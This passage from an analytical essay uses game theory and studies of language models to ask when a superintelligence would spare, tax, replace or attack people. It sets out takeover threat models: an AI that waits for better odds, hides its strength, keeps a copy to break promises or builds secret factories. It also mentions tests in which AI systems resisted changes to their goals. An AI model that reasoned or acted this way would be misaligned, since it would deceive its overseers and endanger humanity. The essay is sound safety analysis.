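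A second objection is that AIs loyal to their users could warn them of the danger and help them bargain. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because companies and governments that insisted on human oversight would lose ground to those that didn't. Their argument relies on competitive pressure, so it is weakest where a few governments could agree on limits and enforce them. If people had already lost their jobs, wealth and political influence by the time a superintelligence arrived, they would have little to sell it and little means of resisting it.

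### Useful and badly treated

Farmed animals are useful and plentiful, and many of them live badly. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that more than 25 billion chickens are alive at any one time, far more than any species of wild bird. Farmers feed them, shelter them and protect them from predators, much as Olson's rancher protects his cattle.

In *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (2008), Toby Knowles and colleagues assessed how well 51,000 chickens on British farms could walk. At an average age of 40 days, 27.6% walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk at all. Breeders had selected the birds to grow quickly, which made them more valuable but also caused much of their suffering, because their legs often couldn't support the weight. Farmers lose money when birds die, but a lame bird that reaches full weight may still be profitable.

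Being useful to people doesn't protect every member of a species. Hatcheries in most countries kill male chicks from egg-laying breeds soon after they hatch, because they can't lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. A superintelligence that needed people for one kind of work might likewise keep only those who could do it.

People might fare better than chickens if a superintelligence wanted them for their judgement or inventiveness, because exhausted or frightened people invent little. If it wanted only to study human biology, it might treat them the way people now treat laboratory mice.

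### How long usefulness could last

Being useful could keep people alive if their work was worth more than the resources they needed, for as long as no machine could do it using fewer resources. It could protect them from misery only if misery would make their work worse. It could let them flourish only if the work required health, knowledge and liberty, or if employers had to compete for workers who were free to leave.

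This protection could last for some time if chips stayed scarce or some tasks proved unusually hard to automate. Salib and Goldstein suggest that human hands might remain better than robots at certain delicate jobs, and that training data for some kinds of work might be hard to get. But even a large human advantage can disappear quickly. Suppose a person uses the equivalent of 2,000 watts, and a machine that does the same work needs 100,000. If engineers halve the machine's power use every three years, it will use less power than the person after about 17 years. If each halving takes ten years, it will take about 56 years.

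## How the time horizon changes the answer

Hall's and Thompson's arguments that a superintelligence would treat people well both rely on the system being patient. Patience makes a system care more about the goods, such as zinc, that people will produce next year, but also about everything else it could do with the future, including running the world without people. If a machine will be able to do a person's work more cheaply in 17 years, a system that looks 50 years ahead has a reason to plan for that now.

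### A system that looks only a little way ahead

A short-sighted system that already has power over people would probably plunder them. With the figures used earlier, it does so if its discount factor is below 0.5. It would also have no reason to limit slow damage such as pollution, which Thompson notes his model of the ruler covers too. A patient system would keep pollution to a level that people could sustain.

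A short-sighted system that doesn't yet have power may never try to get it. Suppose a takeover requires giving up 1 unit of value a year for ten years of preparation, and then brings in 1,000. A system with a discount factor of 0.5 values that prize at slightly less than 1 today and the sacrifice at about 2, so it doesn't prepare. With a factor of 0.9, the prize is worth 349 and the sacrifice is about 6.5, so it does.

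This protection lasts only while power takes a long time to get. If the preparations took one year, the prize would be worth 500 even to the short-sighted system. People might also hand it power. A company could put such a system in charge of an electricity grid because it seemed to have no ambitions, and the system could then plunder without having planned anything.

### Adding replacement to the ruler's choices

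Thompson's ruler can tax people or rob them, but it can't replace them. To see what difference this makes, keep the earlier figures (10 from stealing everything, 6 a year from tax, and 2 a year after a theft) and add a third plan with invented numbers. The system seizes the 10 that people have, spends 20 on removing them and building machines in their place, and collects 7 a year from the next year on. With a discount factor of δ, this plan is worth

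**10 − 20 + 7δ/(1 − δ)**

With a discount factor of 0.9, taxing people forever is worth 6/(1 − 0.9), or 60. Replacing them is worth 10 − 20 + 63, or 53, so the system keeps taxing them. With a discount factor of 0.95, taxing is worth 120 and replacing them is worth 10 − 20 + 133, or 123, so the system replaces them.

| Discount factor | Steal everything | Tax people | Replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
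| 0.3 | 10.9 | 8.6 | −7 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 12 | −3 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 60 | 53 |
| 0.95 | 48 | 120 | 123 |
| 0.99 | 208 | 600 | 683 |

The system plunders people if its discount factor is below 0.5, taxes them if the factor is between 0.5 and about 0.94, and replaces them if the factor is higher. People are therefore safest under a moderately patient system.

The system wouldn't need superhuman patience to prefer replacement. It gives up 16 in the first year, ending with −10 instead of 6, and gains an extra 1 in every later year. That is a return of 6.25% a year, which many human investors would accept.

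The reversal depends on the assumption that replacement yields more than taxation.

| Yearly yield after replacement | Discount factor above which the system replaces people |
|---|---|
| 6 or less | None is high enough |
| 6.1 | 0.994 |
| 7 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.8 |
| 22 | 0.5 |

If machines would yield no more than the tax does, Thompson is right and patience protects people. But if machines would yield even slightly more, a patient enough system gets rid of people. In the last row, the system goes straight from plundering people to replacing them as its patience increases, and never prefers to tax them. Which row is realistic depends on how much people would produce compared with their upkeep.

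Making people harder to remove gives them only limited protection. If replacing them cost 40 instead of 20, the threshold would rise only from 0.94 to 0.97, and no fixed cost would deter a system that cared equally about every future year. The cost could also fall as the system's technology improved. With a discount factor of 0.9, the system taxes people while replacing them costs 20, but it would gain by replacing them once the cost fell below 13, even if its patience and goal stayed the same.

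Replacing people wouldn't have to mean killing them all. The system might move them onto poor land or into shelters if that took no more resources than killing them, but these calculations give it no reason to use more than it has to.

### Why a longer future can mean more conflict

In this model people never fight back. When they can, patience has further effects, and economists disagree about which is stronger.

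People commonly think a longer future encourages cooperation. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó tested this by having people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma that ended at random. They took advantage of one another less when the game was more likely to continue. But the theory doesn't guarantee cooperation, because it also allows many worse outcomes among patient players, as Benoît and Krishna explain in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (1996).

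Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, found that patience could be harmful in a model of conflict over time. The rivals in the model waste more when they value the future more. They also waste more when resources can grow faster, when they start with more, and when fighting is more effective. But the rivals can't settle, so the model doesn't show that patience would make them choose war over peace.

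In *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) model rivals who choose between fighting and settling. A settlement divides what is available today but gives up the chance of a permanent advantage. If doing better than a rival today also means doing better tomorrow, the rewards of victory compound. A rival who cares about the distant future may then prefer to fight, even though war is destructive and neither side has misjudged the other.

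McBride and Skaperdas used this reasoning in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries* (2005) to help explain why conflict is so common in poor countries. *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (2009) reports their laboratory test of it.

In the experiment, two sides compete for a prize of 100 in every round. Each spends 30 a round on defence, such as weapons or lawyers, because neither trusts the other enough to stop. If they split the prize equally, each is left with 20. If either side chooses conflict, 30 of the prize is wasted that round and a random draw decides the winner. The winner then gets the whole 100 in every later round and no longer needs to spend on defence, while the loser gets nothing.

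Conflict therefore wastes 30 once and saves the two sides 60 between them in every later round. It is the better choice for both of them when the chance of another round is higher than

**waste / (waste + combined spending on defence)**

which here is 30/(30 + 60), or one third.

| Chance of another round | Each side's expected total from splitting | Each side's expected total from conflict |
|---|---|---|
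| 0% | 20 | 5 |
| 33% | 30 | 30 |
| 50% | 40 | 55 |
| 75% | 80 | 155 |

Neither side has better than an even chance of winning, yet both do better by fighting if the game is likely to last.

The 72 players, students at the University of California, Los Angeles, saw the options labelled "split" and "flip". They chose conflict ("flip") far more often when the chance of another round was 50% or 75% than when there was only one round. Raising the chance from 50% to 75% made a clear difference in only one of the three sessions, perhaps because some players disliked risk. About two thirds of the players broadly followed the predicted pattern. The experiment shows that people will act on this reasoning when it applies, but not how often it applies outside the laboratory, since the experimenters wrote the rules.

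McBride and Skaperdas say their result requires two conditions: the sides can't make an enforceable long-term agreement to disarm, and conflict changes their future strength in a way that a settlement doesn't. Both could easily hold between people and a superintelligence. The result doesn't contradict the usual theory of repeated games, because that theory relies on the victim being able to retaliate later, and a side that no longer exists can't.

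Patience can also make peace more expensive to keep. When McBride and Skaperdas let the two sides choose how much to spend on weapons, more patient sides spent more. If conflict destroys half of the prize, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly doubles the spending. Both sides would then save more by ending the rivalry for good.

*The Costs of Conflict*, a later paper that uses the same experimental design in some of its trials, suggests an opposite effect, in which people may be less willing to fight now if future conflict would be more destructive. In McBride and Skaperdas's experiment, war does the same damage however heavily armed the sides are. If extra weapons raised the damage from 30 to 80, fighting would be worthwhile only when the chance of another round was above 57%, so patient sides could remain at peace while heavily armed.

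A superintelligence far stronger than people would need few resources to guard against them, so destroying them would save it little. But destroying them might also do little damage. If guarding against people took 0.1 units a year and a war would waste 30 units, the system would prefer war only if its discount factor were above 0.997. If the war would waste only 0.1 units, the threshold would be 0.5. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes a similar choice for states, which may prefer to fight if deterring an enemy forever would take more resources than trying to eliminate it.

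McBride and Skaperdas also describe a company that expects to last and faces a new legal challenger every year. It could pay each one to drop the case, but winning in court once would discourage the rest. The more the company values the future, the more willing it is to go to court. A superintelligence that expected to deal with people for centuries might likewise refuse a concession it could easily make, because granting it would encourage the next generation to ask for more.

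### When one side expects to grow stronger

Two sides that both prefer peace to open conflict may still be unable to trust each other. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would rather leave the other alone than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Expecting to live as neighbours for a long time doesn't help, because a dead victim can't retaliate.

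Fearon shows that the same problem can arise when both sides could share what they are fighting over. Say that an AI has an 80% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 40% chance if people do, and that each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the total in a war. The AI could expect 70% from attacking first and people could expect 50%, so neither would accept less. Those shares add up to 120%, so no division gives both sides enough. If the AI's chances were 55% and 45% instead, each side would accept 45%, and they could agree to share.

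Growing power creates a similar problem. According to Powell, large and rapid shifts in power can explain wars of this kind, as well as wars in which a declining state attacks before it weakens further. The rising side would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but it can't bind itself to keep that promise, so the declining side has a reason to attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

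Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of winning a war against people now and will have a 99% chance in five years. A war would permanently destroy a tenth of all resources, and the winner would take the rest. By fighting now, people could expect 63% of all resources (70% of the remaining 90%). If they wait five years, the AI could expect about 89% from a war, so people could hope for no more than about 11% in a peaceful division.

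The AI could offer people everything for the first five years. With a discount factor of 0.95, those years make up about 23% of the value of the whole future. People's 11% share of the rest adds about 8%, for a total of 31%. This is far below the 63% they could expect from fighting, so they would do better to attack at once.

If the AI's power grew more slowly, people would have longer to enjoy the good years, and peace would be possible. The shift in power would have to take more than 17 years with a discount factor of 0.95, and more than 87 years with a factor of 0.99. Patience makes peace harder here because patient people give more weight to the years when they will be weak.

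States might face the same choice before any superintelligence existed. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on LessWrong, uses Fearon's argument to claim that pre-emptive war is a significant risk as one state approaches superintelligence. That state's rivals would have to decide whether to trust promises that nobody could enforce once it had superintelligence.

Better information about an AI's goals wouldn't necessarily prevent such a war. Powell points out that Britain became more confident during 1939 that it faced an enemy it was unwilling to satisfy. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the prime minister that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. If people learned to read an AI's goals and found them unacceptable, they would have more reason to attack.

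### Waiting for better odds

The rising side has the opposite incentive. Monteiro and Debs (2018) observe in *An Economic Theory of War* that rising states never start wars in Fearon's and Powell's models, because they would rather let their power grow. This isn't a reliable rule, since Monteiro and Debs give Germany and Japan in the Second World War as examples of weak but rising states that went to war anyway. Still, one would expect an AI that could foresee its own progress to wait.

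The AI in the example would win 30% of the time if it attacked now and 99% of the time if it waited. If victory is worth 1,000 and defeat is worth 0, attacking now is worth 300. A later attack is worth 990 when it comes, but the AI has to discount that for the delay. Ignoring anything it earns in the meantime, the AI should be willing to wait for the times listed below.

| Discount factor | Longest worthwhile wait, in whole years |
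|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 23 |
| 0.99 | 118 |

A very patient AI could therefore treat people well for more than a century and still intend to attack them. People alive during that time would benefit, and many would not live long enough to see the good treatment end.

Waiting is less attractive if the AI might be replaced. If there is a 10% chance each year that people will replace it with a newer model, even an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 should wait no more than 10 years. An AI that was certain to be replaced next year would be the declining side, and it might attack at once even with only a 30% chance of success. The AI in Salib and Goldstein's game is in a similar position, because its owner wants to replace it. They cite recent tests in which AI systems resisted attempts to change their goals. Replacing AIs often could therefore provoke some of them to rebel,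 but an attack with a 30% chance of success is less dangerous to people than one with a 99% chance.

A waiting AI would also have a reason to hide how strong it was. Fearon gives the example of Japan before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders thought they were almost certain to win, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Russia refused Japan's offers of compromise partly because it thought Japan wouldn't dare to fight. Japan couldn't just tell the Russians that its army was better than it looked, because they would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

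An AI could be in the same position. If it revealed its abilities to get a better deal, people might use the warning to limit its power. If it kept them secret, people might turn down an offer they would have accepted if they had known how strong the AI was. Secrecy could therefore cause a war even if the AI was willing to compromise.

### Whether a superintelligence could bind itself

Both sides could avoid the war in the five-year example if the AI could commit permanently to a split. If people fight now, they can expect 63% and the AI 27%, with the war destroying the other 10%. Both would be better off if the AI could bind itself to take 35% and leave people 65%.

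But the AI has to compare this with what it could get by hiding its progress. If people didn't realise its odds were about to improve, it could wait five years and then expect about 89% of everything, which is worth about 69% today. It would therefore rather say nothing. A self-interested AI has a reason to bind itself mainly when people can see its power growing and can still stop it.

Some promises, such as the limits on taxation that Thompson suggests, would serve the AI's interests even after it became powerful. In the example with replacement, suppose people trusted such a promise and produced enough extra to raise the AI's yearly income from 6 to 7.5. Machines yield only 7, so the AI would have no reason to replace people, however patient it was. The promise would hold without enforcement until machines could yield more than 7.5.

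Human rulers have made promises believable by giving others the power to punish them. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), which Thompson cites, that England's government could borrow far more after the revolution of 1688 because Parliament had gained real control over the crown's finances. Parliament had also just helped replace a king, so his successor had reason to take it seriously. A superintelligence that wanted people to trust it might similarly have to leave them a way to punish it.

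One way would be for the system to post a bond, something valuable that it would lose if it broke its word. Thompson mentions such bonds among the penalties people might impose while they were still strong enough. In the example with replacement, the bond has to be worth at least as much as the system would gain by replacing people instead of taxing them.

| Discount factor | Gain from breaking the promise | Equivalent in years of tax |
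|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 83 | 14 |
| 0.999 | 983 | 164 |

A more patient system needs a much larger bond, because it gives more weight to the extra income from machines. People would also have to keep the bond out of the system's reach, for example by controlling explosives inside factories that it couldn't quickly rebuild. The system would then have to trust people not to set off the explosives or use them for blackmail, and it would have a strong reason to build other factories in secret.

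The AI could instead limit its own growth. If its chance of winning the war rose only from 30% to 50%, people could hope to keep 55% of everything after the first five years. Together with everything they received during those years, this would be worth about 65% of the future to them, slightly more than the 63% they could expect from fighting. But people would have to be able to measure the AI's power and notice if it was hiding some of it.

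An AI might bind itself more securely by rewriting itself to value its promises, as Bostrom suggests. The methods that Finnveden and colleagues describe for preserving goals could then keep the change in place. People would still need to check that the change was real and that any successor the AI built would inherit it. The AI could also keep an unchanged copy of itself and let that copy break the promise.

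People would be best placed to ask for such checks while the AI still had something to lose by refusing. Once it had a 99% chance of winning, their trust might be worth very little to it, and it would gain almost nothing by making a promise it couldn't break.

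## How the answer depends on what the system wants

An AI that is 99% sure of winning a war gains almost nothing by promising to keep the peace, but it would start the war only if it wanted what victory would bring. Most of the examples so far have assumed a system that can always use more resources, such as a paperclip-maker. A system with a different goal could leave people alone even if it were just as sure of winning.

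Suppose people offer a system a quarter of all resources if it keeps the peace. If it attacks instead, it gets everything with probability p and nothing otherwise. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, peace is worth 0.25 and attacking is worth p, so it attacks if p is more than 0.25. If it values the square root of its share, peace is worth 0.5, so it attacks only if p is more than 0.5. If a fifth of all resources is enough for everything it wants, the offer satisfies it, and it gains nothing by attacking even if it is certain to win.

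The system's goal also determines how much people would need to offer it. The last column is for a system that values each extra bit of resources equally until it has a fifth of the total, and places no value on any more after that.

| AI's chance of winning | Share it needs if it values resources in proportion | Share it needs if it values their square root | Share it needs if a fifth is enough |
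|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 18% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 19.8% |

The square-root system is risk-averse, so it prefers a safe payoff to a gamble with a somewhat higher average. It would therefore accept a much smaller share to avoid a war whose outcome is in doubt. When its chance of winning is 99%, though, it wants almost as much as a system that doesn't mind risk. A superintelligence would probably be in the bottom row, where risk aversion hardly matters and people depend on there being a limit to how much the system wants.

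Some goals would make a system bolder. If it wanted to complete a single project that required half of all resources, a quarter of them would be worth nothing to it, so it would attack however small its chance of winning.

### Paying a cautious AI

A goal is bounded if there is a limit to how much value any amount of resources could add. A system that values the square root of its wealth is cautious, but its goal isn't bounded, so it will accept even a long-shot gamble if the prize is large enough. It would give up a guaranteed $100 for a 1% chance of anything over $1 million, and the resources of the universe are worth far more than that.

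The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill therefore recommend training AIs to treat wealth as having a limited value, in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). In their main example, an AI with w dollars values them at

**1 − e^(−0.01w)**

so that $100 is worth about 0.63, $394 is worth about 0.98, and the whole universe is worth 1. Suppose this AI has a 50% chance of rebelling successfully, and thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. Rebelling is worth 0.5. Cooperating for $394 is worth 0.51 × 0.98, which is very slightly more. If the AI discounts later payments by 10% a year, that comes to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

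The payment could be even smaller if the AI trusted people more.

| Chance that people pay, in the AI's view | Smallest whole-dollar payment that prevents rebellion |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None is enough |
| 51% | $394 |
| 60% | $180 |
| 90% | $82 |
| 99% | $71 |

An AI that cares little about how much it gets would mainly compare its chance of winning with its chance of being paid. People could easily keep a promise to pay such an AI, and could build up a record of doing so. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would want more than half the universe at the same odds, and might reasonably doubt that people would hand it over.

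Thornley and MacAskill accept that no deal is possible with an AI so powerful that it is more confident of winning than it could be of people keeping any promise. A superintelligence that was 99.9% sure of winning would have to be even surer of being paid before it accepted a deal. They hope to make deals with weaker AIs first, including early versions of the same system that can't tell whether an opportunity to rebel is a test. People could pay those AIs to reveal that they were misaligned, or to help align their successors.

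Risk aversion is also useful only up to a point. If the AI were much more risk-averse, it would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that developers can make AI agents more risk-averse through character training, which teaches a model a set of traits. Describing what the model is like worked better than giving it procedures to follow. But in practice, developers can train models only on small gambles, and the caution would have to hold when a model could gain control of the world. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to study whether caution learned at low stakes carries over to higher ones (*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*). No such experiment can safely include a real opportunity to take over.

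Developers might also find that an AI already wants something easy to provide. Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) that they should consider providing it, as long as they haven't caught the AI behaving dangerously and providing it wouldn't risk giving the AI larger ambitions. The AI would then gain less by disempowering the developers.

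### Why a satisfied system might still seize control

A system that has enough resources for its purposes may still want to make sure it keeps them. Suppose a system needs a fifth of all resources for a project, and there is a 0.1% chance each year that people will take its share away. If the project lasts 100 years, the system has about a 90% chance of finishing it in peace, so it should seize control only if its chance of success is higher than that. If the project lasts 1,000 years, its chance of finishing in peace falls to about 37%, so it should seize control at any chance of success above 37%.

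Offering this system a larger share wouldn't help, because it has no use for more. People could do better by making its existing share more secure, for example with the property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. If people cut the yearly risk to 0.001%, the system would have a 99% chance of completing even the longer project. But a superintelligence might be more than 99% sure of winning.

Similar problems arise with a goal confined to a single task, as with Bostrom's system that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. Suppose an AI is 99% sure it has finished its task, and taking over another power station to run more checks would make it 99.9% sure. If it wants nothing else, it has no better use for the power station and will take it. It would stop only if its goal also counted taking the power station as a loss greater than 0.9% of the value of finishing the task.

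Confining the goal to one place has the same weakness. A system that wanted only to keep the lights on in one town would need few resources, and most people would live far from it. But if a distant country could bomb the town, the system's goal would give it a reason to disarm that country but no reason to care what happened to the people there.

Thornley and MacAskill consider whether risk-averse AIs would seize control to prevent disasters. They argue that such an AI cares almost as much about softening a disaster as about preventing it. If its pay would let it achieve a little of what it wants even in bad times, it should prefer a likely payment to a less likely takeover. They also consider one that wants paperclips and worries that people's unpredictable behaviour could greatly change how many the world makes in the long run. Taking over would reduce that uncertainty, but they calculate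 that this gives the AI only a tiny reason to rebel, which slightly higher pay would outweigh. Both answers assume that the AI is more likely to be paid than to succeed in taking over.

A system with a bounded goal may also have a small unbounded one. Suppose a system gets 100 units of value from having a fifth of all resources, and up to 1 further unit in proportion to its total share. Peace with a quarter of all resources is worth 100.25 units, and a successful attack that wins everything is worth 101. The system attacks if its chance of winning is above about 99.3%. The unbounded goal would make no practical difference in an AI of moderate power, but it could determine what a superintelligence does.

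### A very small concern for people

Even a system that could always use more resources might spare people if it cared about them slightly. The AI researcher Paul Christiano is closely associated with this argument. In a comment on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. An AI willing to give up a millionth of its resources to keep people alive should therefore spare them.

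If people's survival were one of the system's final goals, it would have a reason to protect them out of concern rather than self-interest. That concern might protect people even when they are neither useful nor dangerous to the system.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar estimate of the resources needed to keep people alive. Earth receives a tiny share of the Sun's light, and he thinks the AI's main loss would come from a delay to its industrial expansion, probably of less than a month and very likely of less than a year. He puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Preserving the Earth's environment would take more than keeping people in shelters, but probably still less than a billionth.

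Christiano expects AIs to care somewhat about people, partly because people care somewhat about weaker creatures. He thinks humanity would spend more than a millionth of its resources on what such creatures want. AIs might acquire at least a trace of the same attitude, because they learn from human writing and developers reward them for acting kindly. Yudkowsky replies that human kindness came from particular features of our history that AI training doesn't reproduce, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours. Christiano answers that if many separate features each made people kinder, other minds could easily have some features that do the same.

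Humans are the only example we have of a highly intelligent species, so neither side can settle whether an AI would have any concern for people. Christiano's reply makes it hard to justify near certainty that it would have none, particularly when so little would be enough. But kind behaviour in training, or in any other trial that people control, is weak evidence of such concern.

An AI that cares only slightly about people might also fail to spare them during a takeover. Suppose it would give up at most a millionth of its resources to keep people alive, but killing them would raise its chance of winning from 95% to 96%. That extra percentage point is worth 10,000 times as much to it as their lives. Once it had won, the same AI might take good care of any survivors.

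One of Greenblatt's three reasons why a small concern for people might not be enough even after a takeover is that the AI might be impatient. With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, waiting a month would lose it about 0.08% of everything it values, which is more than 800 times the millionth it would give up for people. Patience would therefore help people here, though it could make a wholly indifferent system more dangerous. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would also have less reason to take over and would be more willing to accept a deal.

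Several AIs might also be racing to expand, and any that slowed down for people would lose much of its share to the others. Or an AI might never get around to acting on such a minor goal, just as people often fail to do small favours they would be glad to have done.

Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to spare people, and about a 20% chance that the motive would be too weak. Together these give a roughly 70% chance that the AI would have a strong enough motive to spare people. After adding other dangers, such as deaths during the takeover, he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25% and expects about half of all people to die on average. He calls his notes low-effort and very speculative. His 85% includes AIs that would spare people to please aliens or other outside powers, which is a form of self-interest.

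A reader who commented on the notes gave an AI at most a 10% to 15% chance of caring about people even a little, and about a 1% chance of learning that preference in training. John Clark Levin, writing on LessWrong, disagrees with Greenblatt in another way. He expects either relatively few deaths or complete extinction, partly because people would fight back before an AI's factories could kill them as a side effect. If he is right, people's survival may depend more on how the AI takes over than on how generous it would be afterwards.

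### When people are part of the goal

Soares accepts that a superintelligence could give people enjoyable lives with a trillionth of its resources if it spent them in precisely the right way, but he doubts it would spend them that way. He and Yudkowsky develop this doubt in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between a system that fully shares human values but gives them little weight, and one that shares only a few of those values, or distorted versions of them. The first might leave people a small but pleasant place to live, while the second might preserve people only after editing them to suit its other preferences. They compare the second system to human conservationists, many of whom would gladly remove agonising parasites from nature if they could.

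Suppose a system would give up a millionth of its resources for people to exist and another millionth for them to be calm and predictable. It could satisfy both preferences by altering people's brains, whereas leaving them free would satisfy only the first. Because it cares slightly about people existing, the system would then keep them alive, but in a form they might consider as bad as death.

An AI that wanted to give people what they want could also go wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that grants any wish within a fixed energy budget, until someone wishes for humanity's destruction. In another of their examples, an AI governs people forever by the values of the 2020s, however much people come to dislike those values. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and the examples don't show that most forms of concern would turn out badly. An AI that cared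 about people's wishes might ask them before making changes, and people could refuse, but refusing would only help if the AI cared about the refusal.

Risk aversion could make an AI that cares about people more dangerous. Thornley and MacAskill describe a risk-averse AI whose only final goal is human welfare. Such an AI might try to drive humanity extinct to remove a tiny chance of a future full of suffering. They advise against combining strong risk aversion with an unrestricted goal of maximising welfare, and prefer AIs that follow instructions within firm limits.

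A system indifferent to people would not want to harm them as an end in itself, but a system with goals about people might. Greenblatt gives about an 8% chance that an AI would cause many deaths because it wanted to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and a 4% chance that it would cause extinction for the same reason. He also mentions that an AI might hurt people to threaten someone who cared about them, which could lead to outcomes worse than death. Giving an AI goals about people could therefore improve their chances of survival but add some risk of severe misery.

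### Whether better reasoning makes models more cooperative

Experiments with present AI systems can test whether models cooperate more when they reason for longer or have more incentive to consider the future, but they can't show how a superintelligence would treat people. The players are usually about equally strong, the points have no use outside the game, and the models may have read about the games during training. No experiment gives a model lasting power over people who can't respond. The results are still evidence against the claim that more reasoning naturally leads to more cooperation.

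*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested that claim with a public goods game. Each of four players either keeps some points or puts them in a shared fund, which the experimenters double and divide equally. A player who contributes 100 points gets back only 50, so each does best by keeping the points, but all four do better if everyone contributes than if no one does.

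OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when Li and Shirado made it reason through 15 steps first. They then compared ordinary models with versions designed to reason before answering, running each game 100 times.

| Model | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16 | 20 |
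| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (reasoning) | 96 | 93 |

Reasoning reduced cooperation in all four families, but by very different amounts. Claude still cooperated almost every time with reasoning, while DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without it. How developers trained a model may therefore matter at least as much as whether it reasons. Developers have since released successors to every model in the table.

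These games had only one round, so a self-interested player had no reason to cooperate. Li and Shirado also had groups of four models play ten rounds of the public goods game. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more by taking advantage of GPT-4o's contributions, which gradually shrank.

This looks like the short-sighted behaviour that optimists expect intelligence to correct, though o1 might have contributed more if it had known that it would meet the same players again. Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, because they didn't want the models to draw on published advice about repeated games.

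The reasoning models also differed from the ordinary ones in how often they punished unfairness. When another player had treated a third party unfairly, GPT-4o gave up some of its own points to punish the offender in 98 of 100 trials, while the reasoning model o1 did so in 59. But DeepSeek's reasoning model punished slightly more often than its ordinary one. If future AIs were as reluctant to punish as o1, they would be poor enforcers of the laws that Hanson hopes would protect people.

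### Whether models respond to a longer future

A self-interested player should care whether a game is likely to continue. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it defected permanently after the other player defected once. This kind of retaliation, also seen in the example of the two construction firms, can ruin a profitable relationship after a single mistake. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times since the study.

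*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) varied the chance that a repeated prisoner's dilemma would end after each round. When that chance rose from 10% to 25%, Google's Gemini cooperated again after the other player exploited it only 1.7% of the time, down from 3.4%. At 75%, Gemini always defected. OpenAI's models became more forgiving as the chance of ending rose, and at 75% they always cooperated. Both companies have since released newer models.

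With the construction firms' payoffs, cooperating is in a player's interest only if there is at least a 50% chance of another round, so Gemini acted much as a self-interested player should at 75%. OpenAI's models were more pleasant to deal with, but they were kindest when they had least to gain, which self-interest can't explain. A weak player would therefore be safer with them than with Gemini. Gemini's behaviour is closer to what people should expect from a superintelligence that treated them well only because it expected future benefits.

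Newer results don't show models responding consistently to the prospect of future interaction either. *CoopEval* (2026) found, as earlier studies had, that changing the chance of another round made little difference to how much repetition helped models cooperate. Letting models propose contracts was more promising, because one well-designed proposal was often enough to make cooperation the best choice for everyone. This gives some support to Salib and Goldstein's hopes for trade, though their AIs would still need someone able to enforce the contracts.

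In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that could talk to each other played a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the construction firms' game. They cooperated about 89% to 95% of the time through round 15. This cooperation could have been perfectly rational, but only because nobody had told the models when the game would end.

*The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that a longer memory erodes models' intention to cooperate, even though retaliation works only if players remember who cheated. The experiments covered four games and seven open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B. The models were told that there was a 99% chance of another round. Several of them were already old in 2026, and more capable models might use a long history better.

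### How patient present models are

Hall and Thompson expect a superintelligence to be patient because it could last indefinitely. Present models give little support to the idea that patience comes automatically. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire for people to measure how steeply language models discount later payments. A common formula values a sum of A dollars in D days at

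**A / (1 + kD)**

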